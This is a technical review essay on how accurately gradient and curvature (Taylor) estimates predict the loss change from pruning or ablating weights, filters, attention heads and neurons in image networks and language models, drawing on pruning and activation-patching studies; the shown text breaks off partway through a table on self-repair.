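Le Cun and colleagues deleted weights from their digit-reading network in order of saliency and compared the measured error with a prediction made by adding up the deleted weights' saliencies. The two agreed up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30 percent of the network, after which the prediction was too low. The researchers attributed the gap to interactions between weights, which the diagonal approximation ignores and which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to terms beyond the quadratic, which matter more once larger weights are deleted.

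The test was fairly easy because deleting in order of saliency removes the least important weights first, and an estimate should be most accurate for those first 800 deletions. Moderate errors would also be hard to see on the plot's logarithmic decibel scale, where a twofold difference takes up about 3 of the 18 decibels shown.

Deleting the lowest-saliency weights first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same scale.

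Le Cun and colleagues also plotted saliencies for an earlier network with about 10,000 parameters, and the plots led them to remove its entire second-to-last layer. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on new data, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. Whether the layer mattered therefore depends on the measure used, and saliencies estimate only the effect on training error.

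### Scores for whole filters

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, moved from single weights to whole filters. They define importance as the squared loss change,

$$I_m = \big(L(w) - L(w \mid w_m = 0)\big)^2,$$

because some removals lower the loss. A method that ranks by the signed change deletes those components first, however large the change is. Squaring protects any component whose removal changes the loss a lot in either direction, at the price of no longer telling the two directions apart. The first- and second-order estimates of $I_m$ are

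$$(g_m w_m)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big(g_m w_m - \tfrac12 H_{mm}w_m^2\big)^2 .$$

The paper's general second-order formula uses a whole row of the Hessian, but its experiments use only the diagonal, so the second-order part reduces to the usual curvature term for a single deletion. For a gate, the weight is 1, so the first-order score is $L'(1)^2$ and the second-order score is $(L'(1)-\tfrac12L''(1))^2$.

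Molchanov and colleagues judged the scores against oracles, procedures that measure the loss instead of estimating it. The combinatorial oracle tries every set of $k$ filters and keeps the best. This was feasible only for the first layer of a small image network, where the 16 filters form 12,870 different sets of eight. The greedy oracle tests each remaining filter alone, deletes the one whose removal does the least damage, and repeats. For small numbers of deletions the two performed about equally well, so the researchers used the greedy oracle from then on. When they pruned all the hidden layers of the small network, both Taylor scores and Optimal Brain Damage came close to the oracle, while deleting filters with small weights was no better than deleting at random.

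The next experiment used ResNet-18, a deeper network with 94.79 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each score with the greedy oracle for the two convolutional layers inside each residual block and for all layers pooled.

| Score | First layer of block | Second layer of block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order, on gates | 0.968 | 0.849 | 0.957 |
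| First-order, on gates | 0.955 | 0.811 | 0.924 |
| Optimal Brain Damage, on gates | 0.855 | 0.707 | 0.901 |
| First-order, on filter weights | 0.726 | 0.766 | 0.892 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.660 | 0.677 | 0.861 |

Adding the curvature term to the gradient term improves agreement slightly. Dropping the gradient term, as Optimal Brain Damage does, reduces it by more. The last column overstates how well every score performs, because part of the agreement there comes from differences between layers, which are easy to rank. Even weight magnitude reaches 0.861 across all layers, but only about 0.67 inside the blocks.

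A high correlation with the oracle also did not guarantee good pruning for Optimal Brain Damage, which correlated at 0.901 but pruned ResNet-18 badly. Molchanov and colleagues squared its estimates to match their target when computing the correlation, but pruned using the signed values, as the original method prescribes. Some diagonal entries of a deep network's Hessian are negative, so the signed ranking deletes filters with negative estimates first, even when the predicted change in loss is large.

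### Gates next to batch normalisation

The gates in the table sit after batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each filter's output using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples. When Molchanov and colleagues put the gates before batch normalisation instead, the correlation for the first layer of the block fell from 0.955 to 0.275 for the first-order score and from 0.968 to 0.376 for the second-order score. They attribute the fall to the normalisation.

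When batch normalisation uses statistics from the current batch, multiplying a filter's output by any positive number $m$ leaves the loss unchanged, because the normalisation divides $m$ out again. The loss jumps only at $m=0$, when the filter is removed. Apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, all derivatives of the loss with respect to $m$ are zero at $m=1$. An exact quadratic estimate therefore predicts that removing any filter has no effect on the loss, as does an expansion of any higher order.

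Scaling all of a filter's weights has no effect on the loss either, so the products of gradient and weight must sum to zero over the filter, $\sum_s g_s w_s = 0$, however large each product is. This may partly explain their finding that the squared sum $\big(\sum_s g_sw_s\big)^2$ correlates very poorly with measured importance when the set of weights is large. They attribute the poor correlation to average gradients approaching zero as training converges. They switched to $\sum_s (g_sw_s)^2$, whose terms cannot cancel. That sum ranks filters moderately well, as the fourth row of the table shows, but it no longer estimates the loss change from removing the filter.

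### The correlations on ImageNet

Molchanov and colleagues set each filter to zero in turn in experiments on ImageNet, measured the resulting change in loss on a few thousand images, and compared it with the first-order score on gates.

| Network | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Spearman within layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.925 | 0.965 | 0.843 | 0.870 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.798 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.974 |
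| DenseNet-201 | 0.967 | 0.932 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

The paper's claim of more than 93 percent agreement refers to the Spearman column. The Kendall values mean that the score orders between about 91 and 99 percent of filter pairs correctly, which is impressive for a score computed in one backward pass. None of these figures is for a quadratic estimate, because Molchanov and colleagues could not fit the Hessian in memory at this scale.

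They also conclude from the Pearson correlations for ResNet and DenseNet that they can predict the loss change for each neuron almost exactly. This goes too far, because a correlation of 0.925 leaves about 14 percent of the variance unexplained even with the best-fitting straight line, and that line could have any positive slope.

The difference between predicting the ranking of loss changes and predicting their size is clearest for VGG11-BN, with a Spearman correlation of 0.999 and a Pearson correlation of 0.798. A curved relation that always rises produces this combination. The scoring procedure may explain the curve. Molchanov and colleagues square the gradient of each small batch and then average the squares, so the score does not vanish where the average gradient does. They show that near convergence the score becomes a diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix, a common substitute for curvature.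 If the loss change is then roughly proportional to the score, the squared loss change is roughly proportional to the square of the score, which preserves the ranking but makes the relation curved.

### Removing almost every weight

Laurent and colleagues removed nearly all the individual weights from a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from two image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They then measured the training loss before any retraining. They knew of only one earlier paper that reported this loss, and pointed out that without such measurements nobody could tell whether better models of the loss led to pruning criteria that preserved it better.

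The experiment compared four pruning scores. The first is the squared weight, and the second is Optimal Brain Damage with the diagonal of the Gauss–Newton matrix. The third, the linear score, is the absolute value of the gradient term. The fourth, the quadratic score, is the absolute value of the sum of the gradient term and the diagonal curvature term. The table shows the increase in loss after 140 rounds of pruning, averaged over five training runs. Scores were recomputed in every round, and each method used its best setting of an optional penalty on deleting large weights.

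| Network | Weights removed | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.85% | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| PreActResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

For comparison, a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. Magnitude pruning therefore nearly destroys these networks, while pruning with the Taylor scores leaves them damaged but working. On MNIST, validation error rose by 72 percentage points after magnitude pruning and by 15 after pruning with the quadratic score.

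For all three Taylor scores, the number of rounds mattered at least as much as the formula. Without the penalty, pruning with Optimal Brain Damage in a single round made the loss diverge in all five runs. Deleting many weights in the early rounds and fewer later also helped, which keeps the length of the steps more even. Deleting the same number of weights in every round took about ten times as many rounds to reach the same result.

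The linear score nearly matches the quadratic one, and the gap between them is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on MNIST. Laurent and colleagues suggest using the linear score because it needs less computation, which is sensible for pruning in many rounds. We can infer little from this about a single large ablation, where the gradient isn't recomputed along the way. The table reports the damage that each order of deletion caused but not the damage that each score predicted, so it can't be used to check whether the scores predicted the size of the damage accurately.

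### Why the effects of separate removals do not add up

Suppose a researcher removes components $A$ and $B$ together, with weight changes $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$. Writing $Q$ for the quadratic estimate, the expansion gives

$$Q(A\cup B) = Q(A) + Q(B) + \delta_A^\top H_{AB}\,\delta_B ,$$

where $H_{AB}$ is the block of the Hessian that links the weights of $A$ to those of $B$. The gradient terms simply add. All of the interaction sits in the off-diagonal block.

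The same block makes scores inaccurate as other weights are removed. Once $A$ is gone, the gradient at $B$'s weights changes from $g_B$ to about $g_B + H_{BA}\delta_A$, so $B$'s gradient term changes by $\delta_B^\top H_{BA}\,\delta_A$, which is exactly the interaction in the formula above. Recomputing the gradient after each removal therefore accounts for the interaction without computing any off-diagonal part of the Hessian. This is probably also why the linear score did so well over 140 rounds. That score still omits each weight's own curvature term, but in a network with millions of weights the interactions vastly outnumber those terms, and the updated gradients include most of the interactions.

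Whether the off-diagonal block predicts the true interaction depends on how the components combine. Suppose two components each add 2 to an output whose target is 4, with squared error $\tfrac12(\text{output}-4)^2$. Removing either one raises the loss by 2, and removing both raises it by 8. The interaction is the joint increase minus the two separate increases, which is 4, and the off-diagonal term is also 4. In the two-weight network with output $ab$ at $a=b=2$, removing either weight or both raises the loss by 8, so the true interaction is −8. The off-diagonal term is +16, so including it makes the prediction worse.

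Recomputing handles this case correctly. With $a$ at zero, the gradient and curvature for $b$ are both zero, so its new score is 0 and the running total stays at 8. If the researcher had started with $b$, then $b$ would have scored 8 and $a$ would have scored 0. A recomputed score measures how much removing a component adds to the loss, given everything already removed. This is the right measure for compressing a network, but it can make a necessary component look useless to someone trying to explain how the network works.

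Experiments also show that accuracy on individual filters does not carry over to groups. In *OrthoReg*, Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2020) removed random groups containing 10 to 40 percent of the filters in VGG-13, an image network trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10. Over 100 trials, they correlated the squared loss change with the sum of the filters' first-order scores. For the largest groups, the correlation was close to zero, but it stayed high in a second version of the network, which they had retrained with a penalty on overlap between filters in the same layer. The near-zero correlation therefore cannot be due only to large random groups having fairly similar totals, which leaves little variation for a score to predict.

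Lubana and colleagues trace the failure to the cross terms in

$$\Big(\sum_i g_i^\top w_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i (g_i^\top w_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}(g_i^\top w_i)(g_j^\top w_j),$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over filters. Summing individual scores drops the last part. These cross terms come from squaring the loss change, and have nothing to do with the off-diagonal Hessian. Two filters with gradient terms of +1 and −1 have a combined first-order effect of 0, but their squared scores add up to 2. A researcher can avoid this error by keeping the signs until the end. The Hessian interactions remain, and no first-order score made at the intact network contains them.

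On ResNet-18, Molchanov and colleagues found that pruning with scores fixed at the start worked much worse than recomputing the scores after every step. The same was true of the oracle, which measures the actual effect of removing each filter, so knowing exactly what each filter does alone was not enough to choose a large set well. When they removed 10,000 filters from ResNet-101 in one step, the error after fine-tuning was 25.3 percent, 0.68 points higher than that of a network they had pruned gradually. But gradual pruning can take many rounds. Lubana and colleagues count 42 to remove 84 percent of a network's filters at 2 percent a time.

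### Retraining changes the question

Many pruning papers report only the network's performance after fine-tuning, which is further training of the remaining weights. That is the number engineers need, but it does not show whether an estimate of ablation damage was accurate, because fine-tuning can repair the damage.

Laurent and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between the loss increase right after pruning and the gap in validation error after fine-tuning. It was 0.67 for the MNIST network, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for PreActResNet18. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, a single pass through the training data eliminated the quadratic score's advantage over magnitude pruning. A method's results after fine-tuning therefore may not show how accurately it predicts the effect of ablation.

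The terminology can mislead here. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *Influence Function Based Second-Order Channel Pruning*, reserve the name "true loss change" for the change after retraining, and treat the change without retraining as a convenient but unreliable stand-in. In ResNet-32 the two differed markedly. Their estimate of the retrained change is

$$\Delta L_{\text{retrained}} \approx \Delta L_{\text{ablated}} - \tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g ,$$

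with the gradient and Hessian taken at the pruned network. When $H$ is positive definite, the correction can only lower the loss. Like the compensating update in Optimal Brain Surgeon, it suits compression, while for interpretation the quantity to predict is still $\Delta L_{\text{ablated}}$.

### Attention heads

In 2019, Michel and colleagues found that pruning attention heads by their gate scores worked better than pruning them by the measured effect of removing each head alone. They judged the pruning by accuracy for BERT and by BLEU, a score for translation quality, for their translation model. These metrics measure task performance rather than loss, so the experiment does not show how well the gate derivative predicts loss.

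*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) found a similar pattern. Ranking heads by an attribution score gave much better pruning than ranking them by the measured accuracy difference, and about the same result as a Taylor score. One likely reason is that heads interact. Removing a head that has a working backup does little harm, but the head may be essential once the backup is gone. Another is that accuracy is a coarse measure. Removing one head often changes few answers, so many heads are nearly tied, while a derivative of the loss reflects small changes on every example. Either way, a score's agreement with single-head ablations is not a good predictor of how well it works for removing many heads.

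*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes that accuracy, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) and loss can give contradictory rankings of the same attention heads, and that a head essential on one dataset can be redundant on another.

First-order scores are still commonly used to prune attention heads. *Entropy Meets Importance* shows that BERT's accuracy holds up under such pruning to a certain point and then drops sharply, and attributes the drop to the loss of heads that concentrate their attention on decisive words. Scores that are not updated as heads are removed would produce a similar curve. In *Greedy-Gnorm*, Guo and Sheridan (2026) recompute their scores after removing each head. With about 20 percent of its heads left, BERT had an accuracy of 90.08 percent, compared with 96.82 percent for the full model. Their score multiplies the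 sizes of the gradients for a head's query, key and value matrices, and does not estimate a change in loss. They compare it with random removal and with attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. These comparisons vary both the score and whether it is recomputed, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

Heads can be highly redundant. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which attend to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. In each model, it ablated the five strongest induction heads, the larger group containing them, and the rest of that group. Removing the five heads destroyed only 3.6 percent of the measured ability in GPT-2 Large, but up to 63.7 percent in other models. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of removing them and of removing the rest of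 the group added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. Adding separate estimates for those models would overstate the joint damage even if each estimate were perfect.

Recent papers often test a score for attention heads by removing the heads it selects. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) learns gate values and sorts heads into those that help, hinder or do nothing for a task. When it ablated the heads in order, the log-probability of the correct text fell, rose or stayed level as the labels predicted. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compared four rankings of heads by measuring how far mean ablation of the top heads lowers ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads from the paper's own ranking lowered the score from 0.401 to zero, while ablating the top 50 from two older rankings left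 it at 0.292 and 0.337. Ablating only the top five heads from one of the older rankings raised the score from 0.401 to 0.428. Both experiments are useful tests of ranking, but neither uses a Taylor estimate of the loss.

In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) zeroed each attention head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct in turn and measured the increase in loss on 384 to 768 reasoning problems. Measuring every head is therefore practical for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, though it takes far more computation than a gradient. They argue that gradients can be poor guides to the effect of an ablation, but their main comparison is with Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies weight size by activation size and uses no gradients. One backward pass over the same problems would have given a gate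 score for every head to compare with the measured changes in loss.

Sheth and colleagues' results suggest how to design a test that compares predicted and measured changes in loss. In Llama-3, a few heads had very large effects and most heads in layers 15 to 27 had almost none. A rank correlation over all heads would depend heavily on the order of the near-zero ones, which may be mostly noise, and a Pearson correlation would depend on the few large ones. Reporting the predicted and measured change for each of the heads with the largest effects would be more informative. Removing a head also sometimes caused a very large loss on a handful of examples, so Sheth and colleagues took the median over several subsets of the data. A local estimate is unlikely to predict those jumps, and an average over examples can hide whether it succeeded.

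Few pruning papers on language models seem to report both the predicted and the measured loss change for each head or neuron. Interpretability researchers come closer to doing this when they compare first-order estimates with activation patching results.

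## Predicted and measured effects of patching heads and neurons in language models

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. In the indirect-object task, the first prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", and the second swaps the names. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, replaces the activation $a$ of one head or neuron with its activation $\tilde a$ from the second, and recomputes all later layers. This is a resample ablation with a deliberately chosen replacement, and the measured effect is the change in the output. Attribution patching predicts the same effect from the gradient term alone, as $(\tilde a - a)^\top \nabla_a M$, where $M$ is the score the researcher reads from the output.

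Computing this prediction for every component takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Measuring the effects would take a separate forward pass for each neuron activation, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion of them in a 70-billion-parameter model reading a 1,024-token prompt.

The score $M$ is usually the log-probability of the correct next token or the difference between the logits of two possible answers (logits are the raw token scores that a softmax turns into probabilities), averaged over a few dozen or a few hundred prompts from one narrow task. It is rarely the training loss averaged over a dataset. The choice of score affects how accurate a Taylor estimate can be, because the softmax adds curvature. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model. The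 gradient term alone was off by 33 percent for the correct token's logit and by 41 percent for its log-probability. Adding the curvature term reduced these errors to 9 and 15 percent. The errors for probability and log-probability were the same to one decimal place. Zhang and Wang explain that patching a single neuron changed the probability too little for the logarithm's curvature to matter.

### First-order estimates in 2023 and 2024

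*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) plots the predicted effect of patching each edge against the measured effect in a four-layer transformer that completes Python docstrings. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. The prediction explained 27 percent of the variance ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531.

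They took the slope as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope cannot show this when $R^2$ is so low. For least-squares lines, the slope of measured on predicted effects times the slope of predicted on measured effects equals $R^2$. Regressing predicted on measured effects would therefore give a slope of $0.27/0.531 \approx 0.51$, and the same reasoning would then imply that attribution patching halves the effects. Together, the slopes mean that the predicted and measured effects had almost the same spread, but the large predicted effects and the large measured effects were often on different edges.

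The linear estimates for the outlying edges did exceed the measured effects. Syed and colleagues moved each activation gradually from its original value to the replacement and found a concave curve. It climbed steeply at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope gave a larger change than the full replacement produced. Nobody computed a curvature term, but it would have corrected these estimates in the right direction, because concave curves have negative second derivatives.

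Despite the weak agreement between predicted and measured effects, on two of three tasks, keeping the edges with the largest scores recovered known circuits better than a search based on activation patching. These circuits are the sets of edges that earlier researchers had identified by hand for each task. As in pruning, a score can be useful for choosing components even if it doesn't predict the size of their effects.

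Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching misses. One cause of these misses is saturated attention. An attention head weights each earlier position by applying a softmax to scores, which come from multiplying vectors called queries and keys. When only one key changes, that position's weight is a logistic function of its score. Suppose the score is 6 above the others', giving a weight of 0.998, and patching the key lowers the score by 8. The weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. Because the curve is nearly flat at the original score, the gradient term predicts a drop of only 0.020. The curvature term adds 0.079, so the quadratic estimate is about a ninth of the actual drop.

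Kramár and colleagues correct the gradient-based estimate by recomputing the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it removed most of the misses among attention components on a prompt about cities and countries. It does not help with patching a whole head in an early layer, because that changes the queries and keys of many later heads, and the estimate still relies on the gradient through their softmaxes.

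The other cause is cancellation, which occurs when a component raises the score directly but lowers it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. A gradient that overestimates the indirect effect by 10 percent gives −0.99, so the predicted total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer with that layer's gradient set to zero and averages the absolute values of the results. This average is useful for ranking components, but it no longer estimates the change in the output. Averaging over many prompts also reduces the benefit of GradDrop, because the cancellations differ from prompt to prompt.

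In models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching with these changes found the components with the largest effects in far fewer forward passes than the other methods tested. It was only somewhat less efficient on an unrelated pair of prompts than on matched ones. But the researchers tested only how well the method ranks components, and they say they have no evidence on how closely the predicted effect sizes match the measured ones.

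### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang split the error of attribution patching into the second-order term $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$ and the remainder, measured the size of each, and added the second-order term to the estimate. Here $\delta = \tilde a - a$ is the change in the activation, and $H$ is the Hessian of $M$ with respect to the activation. A Hessian-vector product gives $H\delta$ in two backward passes. The first computes the gradient and keeps its computation graph, and the second differentiates $\nabla_a M\cdot\delta$. The whole calculation took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

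The second-order correction has to use the Hessian of the whole remaining network. The second derivative of a neuron's own activation function is easier to obtain, because it is known in closed form. But Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local value and had almost no correlation with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750 percent, far larger than with no correction.

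The experiments covered five families of models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Gemma-2-9B. In the indirect-object task, the names in the prompts were swapped. The greater-than task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year, and the factual task asks for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In both of these tasks, one early token was replaced with a random one. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. For the last column, the patch was split into five equal steps, with a new quadratic estimate made at the start of each.

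| Model and task | Gradient term | Quadratic estimate | Five sub-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 |
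| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 |

The curvature term lowered the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task tested, but the size of the improvement varied widely. It cut the error by more than half for Llama on the first two tasks and by only about 5 percent on the factual one. No method tested brought the error on any factual task below 30 percent. The most impressive result, a fall from 7.41 to 0.62 percent for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task, is hard to interpret because, according to the paper, the task needs a two-digit number to be a single token, and Gemma splits such numbers.

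The quadratic estimate is less accurate than the gradient term alone in only one case, Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, where adding the curvature term more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the higher-order terms the estimate omits outweigh the curvature term. A third-order expansion also failed in this case.

Most components in a model have small effects, and the quadratic estimate is much more accurate for them. The next table shows median relative errors in Pythia-410M over thousands of component-prompt pairs, mostly with factual prompts. Each error is a percentage of the component's own effect, so these figures can't be compared directly with those above.

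| What the patch replaces | Gradient term | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Whole residual stream | 45.4 | 13.6 |

The two rows for neurons describe almost the same intervention. Patching a neuron after its activation function leaves that function out of the expansion, so the gradient term omits less curvature. Kramár and colleagues patched at the same point for this reason. Anyone estimating the effect of removing a neuron can get this improvement without computing a Hessian.

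The quadratic estimate also has a low median error for the replacements that ablation studies use. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the curvature term reduced the median error from 13.2 to 2.2 percent for zero ablation and from 4.9 to 0.9 percent for resampling from another prompt. In Pythia-410M, it halved the median error for zero ablation, from 9.4 to 4.7 percent, on the same task where it went wrong for the five most important components under name-swapping. Reporting only the median would therefore miss that the quadratic estimate can fail on the heads that an interpretability study would be about.

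### The error that remains after five sub-steps

Splitting the patch into smaller steps works because the bound on the remainder grows with the cube of the step size. If $L_3$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the patch, the remainders of $K$ equal sub-steps add up to at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(6K^2)$, so the bound is 25 times smaller with five sub-steps than with one. Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ by probing the Hessian at the start, middle and end of each patch. The resulting bound held for 82 percent of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95 percent in Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because three probes may miss the point where the Hessian changes fastest. In GPT-2 the failures were mostly in the first layer, whose outputs pass through more later computation than those of any other layer.

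This multi-step method predicts the effect of a patch accurately, but that does not show that the ordinary quadratic estimate is accurate. Four of the method's five expansions start from partly patched activations, where the derivatives contain information that isn't available from the intact network. The method also needs ten backward passes per head, by Zhang and Wang's count. Measuring one head's effect directly takes one forward pass with that head patched, plus a forward pass on the original prompt that is shared by all heads. If the method's passes really are separate for each head, activation patching is faster as well as exact.

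The saving comes from treating many heads at once, and here the algebra needs care. Zhang and Wang describe stacking the changes of all components into one vector, computing a single Hessian-vector product and reading off each component's part. For component $i$, that part is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j ,$$

which includes half of its interaction with every other component. The curvature term for patching $i$ alone is $\tfrac12\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i$. If the figures for heads come from the stacked calculation, some of the error in the tables is due to these interactions and would vanish with a separate product for each head. The description does not settle which figures used it.

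Something other than the remainder also seems to limit accuracy. For any smooth score, the sum has to approach the measured effect as the sub-steps get shorter. On Pythia-410M's indirect-object task, however, the error levels off near 18 percent, with little improvement beyond ten sub-steps. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along the same path, levels off at almost the same error, with 17.26 percent at 10 points and 18.47 percent at 35. On the factual tasks, the two methods are within about half a percentage point of each other and at least 30 points from the measured effects. The path they follow may not correspond exactly to the replacement that activation patching makes. This explanation is more likely than a sharp jump in the output, which would probably not affect both methods by the same amount. Until someone resolves this, the high factual errors are weak evidence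 about how badly a Taylor expansion performs on factual recall.

### Rankings and unreliable estimates

The curvature term changes the sizes of the estimates more than their order. Kendall's correlation between predicted and measured rankings of heads ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on the factual task, and the curvature term never raised it by more than 0.015. A correlation of 0.35 means that about a third of all pairs of heads are in the wrong order, though most of those pairs probably involve heads with very small effects.

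A few corrections are still important. In GPT-2, one head in the fifth layer detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest measured effect on the indirect-object task, 0.765. The gradient term alone gives an estimate of 0.174, which ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would discard it. The quadratic estimate is 0.404, which is only about half the measured effect but raises the head to 12th.

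To find such cases without measuring them, Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a M\cdot\delta|},$$

the size of the curvature term relative to the gradient term. For the head above it is 1.32. They recommend treating estimates above about 0.3 as suspect. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, they used the score to detect gradient estimates that were off by more than 50 percent. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad estimate scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, was 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. The threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of those were bad.

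Much of the confusion comes from components with tiny effects, whose relative errors are large but unimportant. When Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest effects, the AUC rose above 0.97 in every model they tested, so the score is more useful than the overall AUC suggests.

The score has two limits that no threshold can fix. First, it detects only problems that show up in the curvature at the starting point. In the example of saturated attention, the score is about 4, a clear warning, yet the corrected estimate is still nine times too small. For a neuron that is off and would switch on during the patch, both terms can be zero, which leaves the score undefined. Second, computing the score requires the curvature term, so anyone who has the score already has the quadratic estimate, and correcting only the flagged components saves nothing. The score can save computation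 when the researcher applies a slower method, such as a multi-step estimate or a real patch, to only the flagged components.

All of these results come from Zhang and Wang's evaluation of their own method, and they reimplemented the method from Kramár and colleagues because no official code existed. A follow-up they co-wrote, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), found that the gradient term's errors are systematic. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error, and a component's error on some prompts predicted its error on others. On a single prompt, many components' errors had the same sign.

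A few real patches can reduce errors of this kind without computing a second derivative, while averaging over more prompts will not remove them. On Gemma-2-9B, measuring a small sample of neurons in each layer and shifting every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computation to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. For average effects on factual completion, corrections learned from separate prompts reduced the error by 75 to 79 percent.

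A method that predicts patching effects accurately in one model can also fail in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instruction, for example from "left" to "right", and patched the attention output of whole layers in the part of each model that generates movements. They scored each patch by the loss on the robot's predicted movement. Predicted and measured effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5, with a p-value of 0.49. That p-value implies about 60 data points, enough to rule out a correlation above roughly 0.35.

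In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching predicted effects near zero or slightly positive when the instruction's direction changed, but the measured effects were strongly negative. Leaving out these changes of direction raised the rank correlation to 0.25 and left the Pearson correlation at about 0.1. Wulff and Cangelosi used no curvature term, and patching a whole layer is a larger step than patching one head, so their study does not show how a quadratic estimate for a single head would perform in these models. It does show that an estimate checked on one model may not hold for another of the same general kind.

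### When later layers compensate

When a researcher removes a head, later layers often compensate by restoring part of the lost output. *The Hydra Effect* reported in 2023 that ablating a whole attention layer caused another to compensate in the same way. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

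Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of the model compensates when a single head is removed. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later head or neuron. Without compensation, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.5, so if the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found partial self-repair for many heads. They found the same in the later layers of other models.

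The size of the repair varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the measured change had no clear relation to the direct effect.

A derivative at the intact network can capture some of this repair, because backpropagation runs through every later layer and the gradient term therefore includes their response to a small change in the head. Whether the gradient term also predicts their response to removing the head depends on how the repair grows as the head's gate $m$ goes from 1 to 0. In each row below, the head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the repair reaches 0.3 when the head is removed.

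| Repair at gate value $m$ | Gradient term | Curvature term | Quadratic estimate | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3(1-m)$ | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
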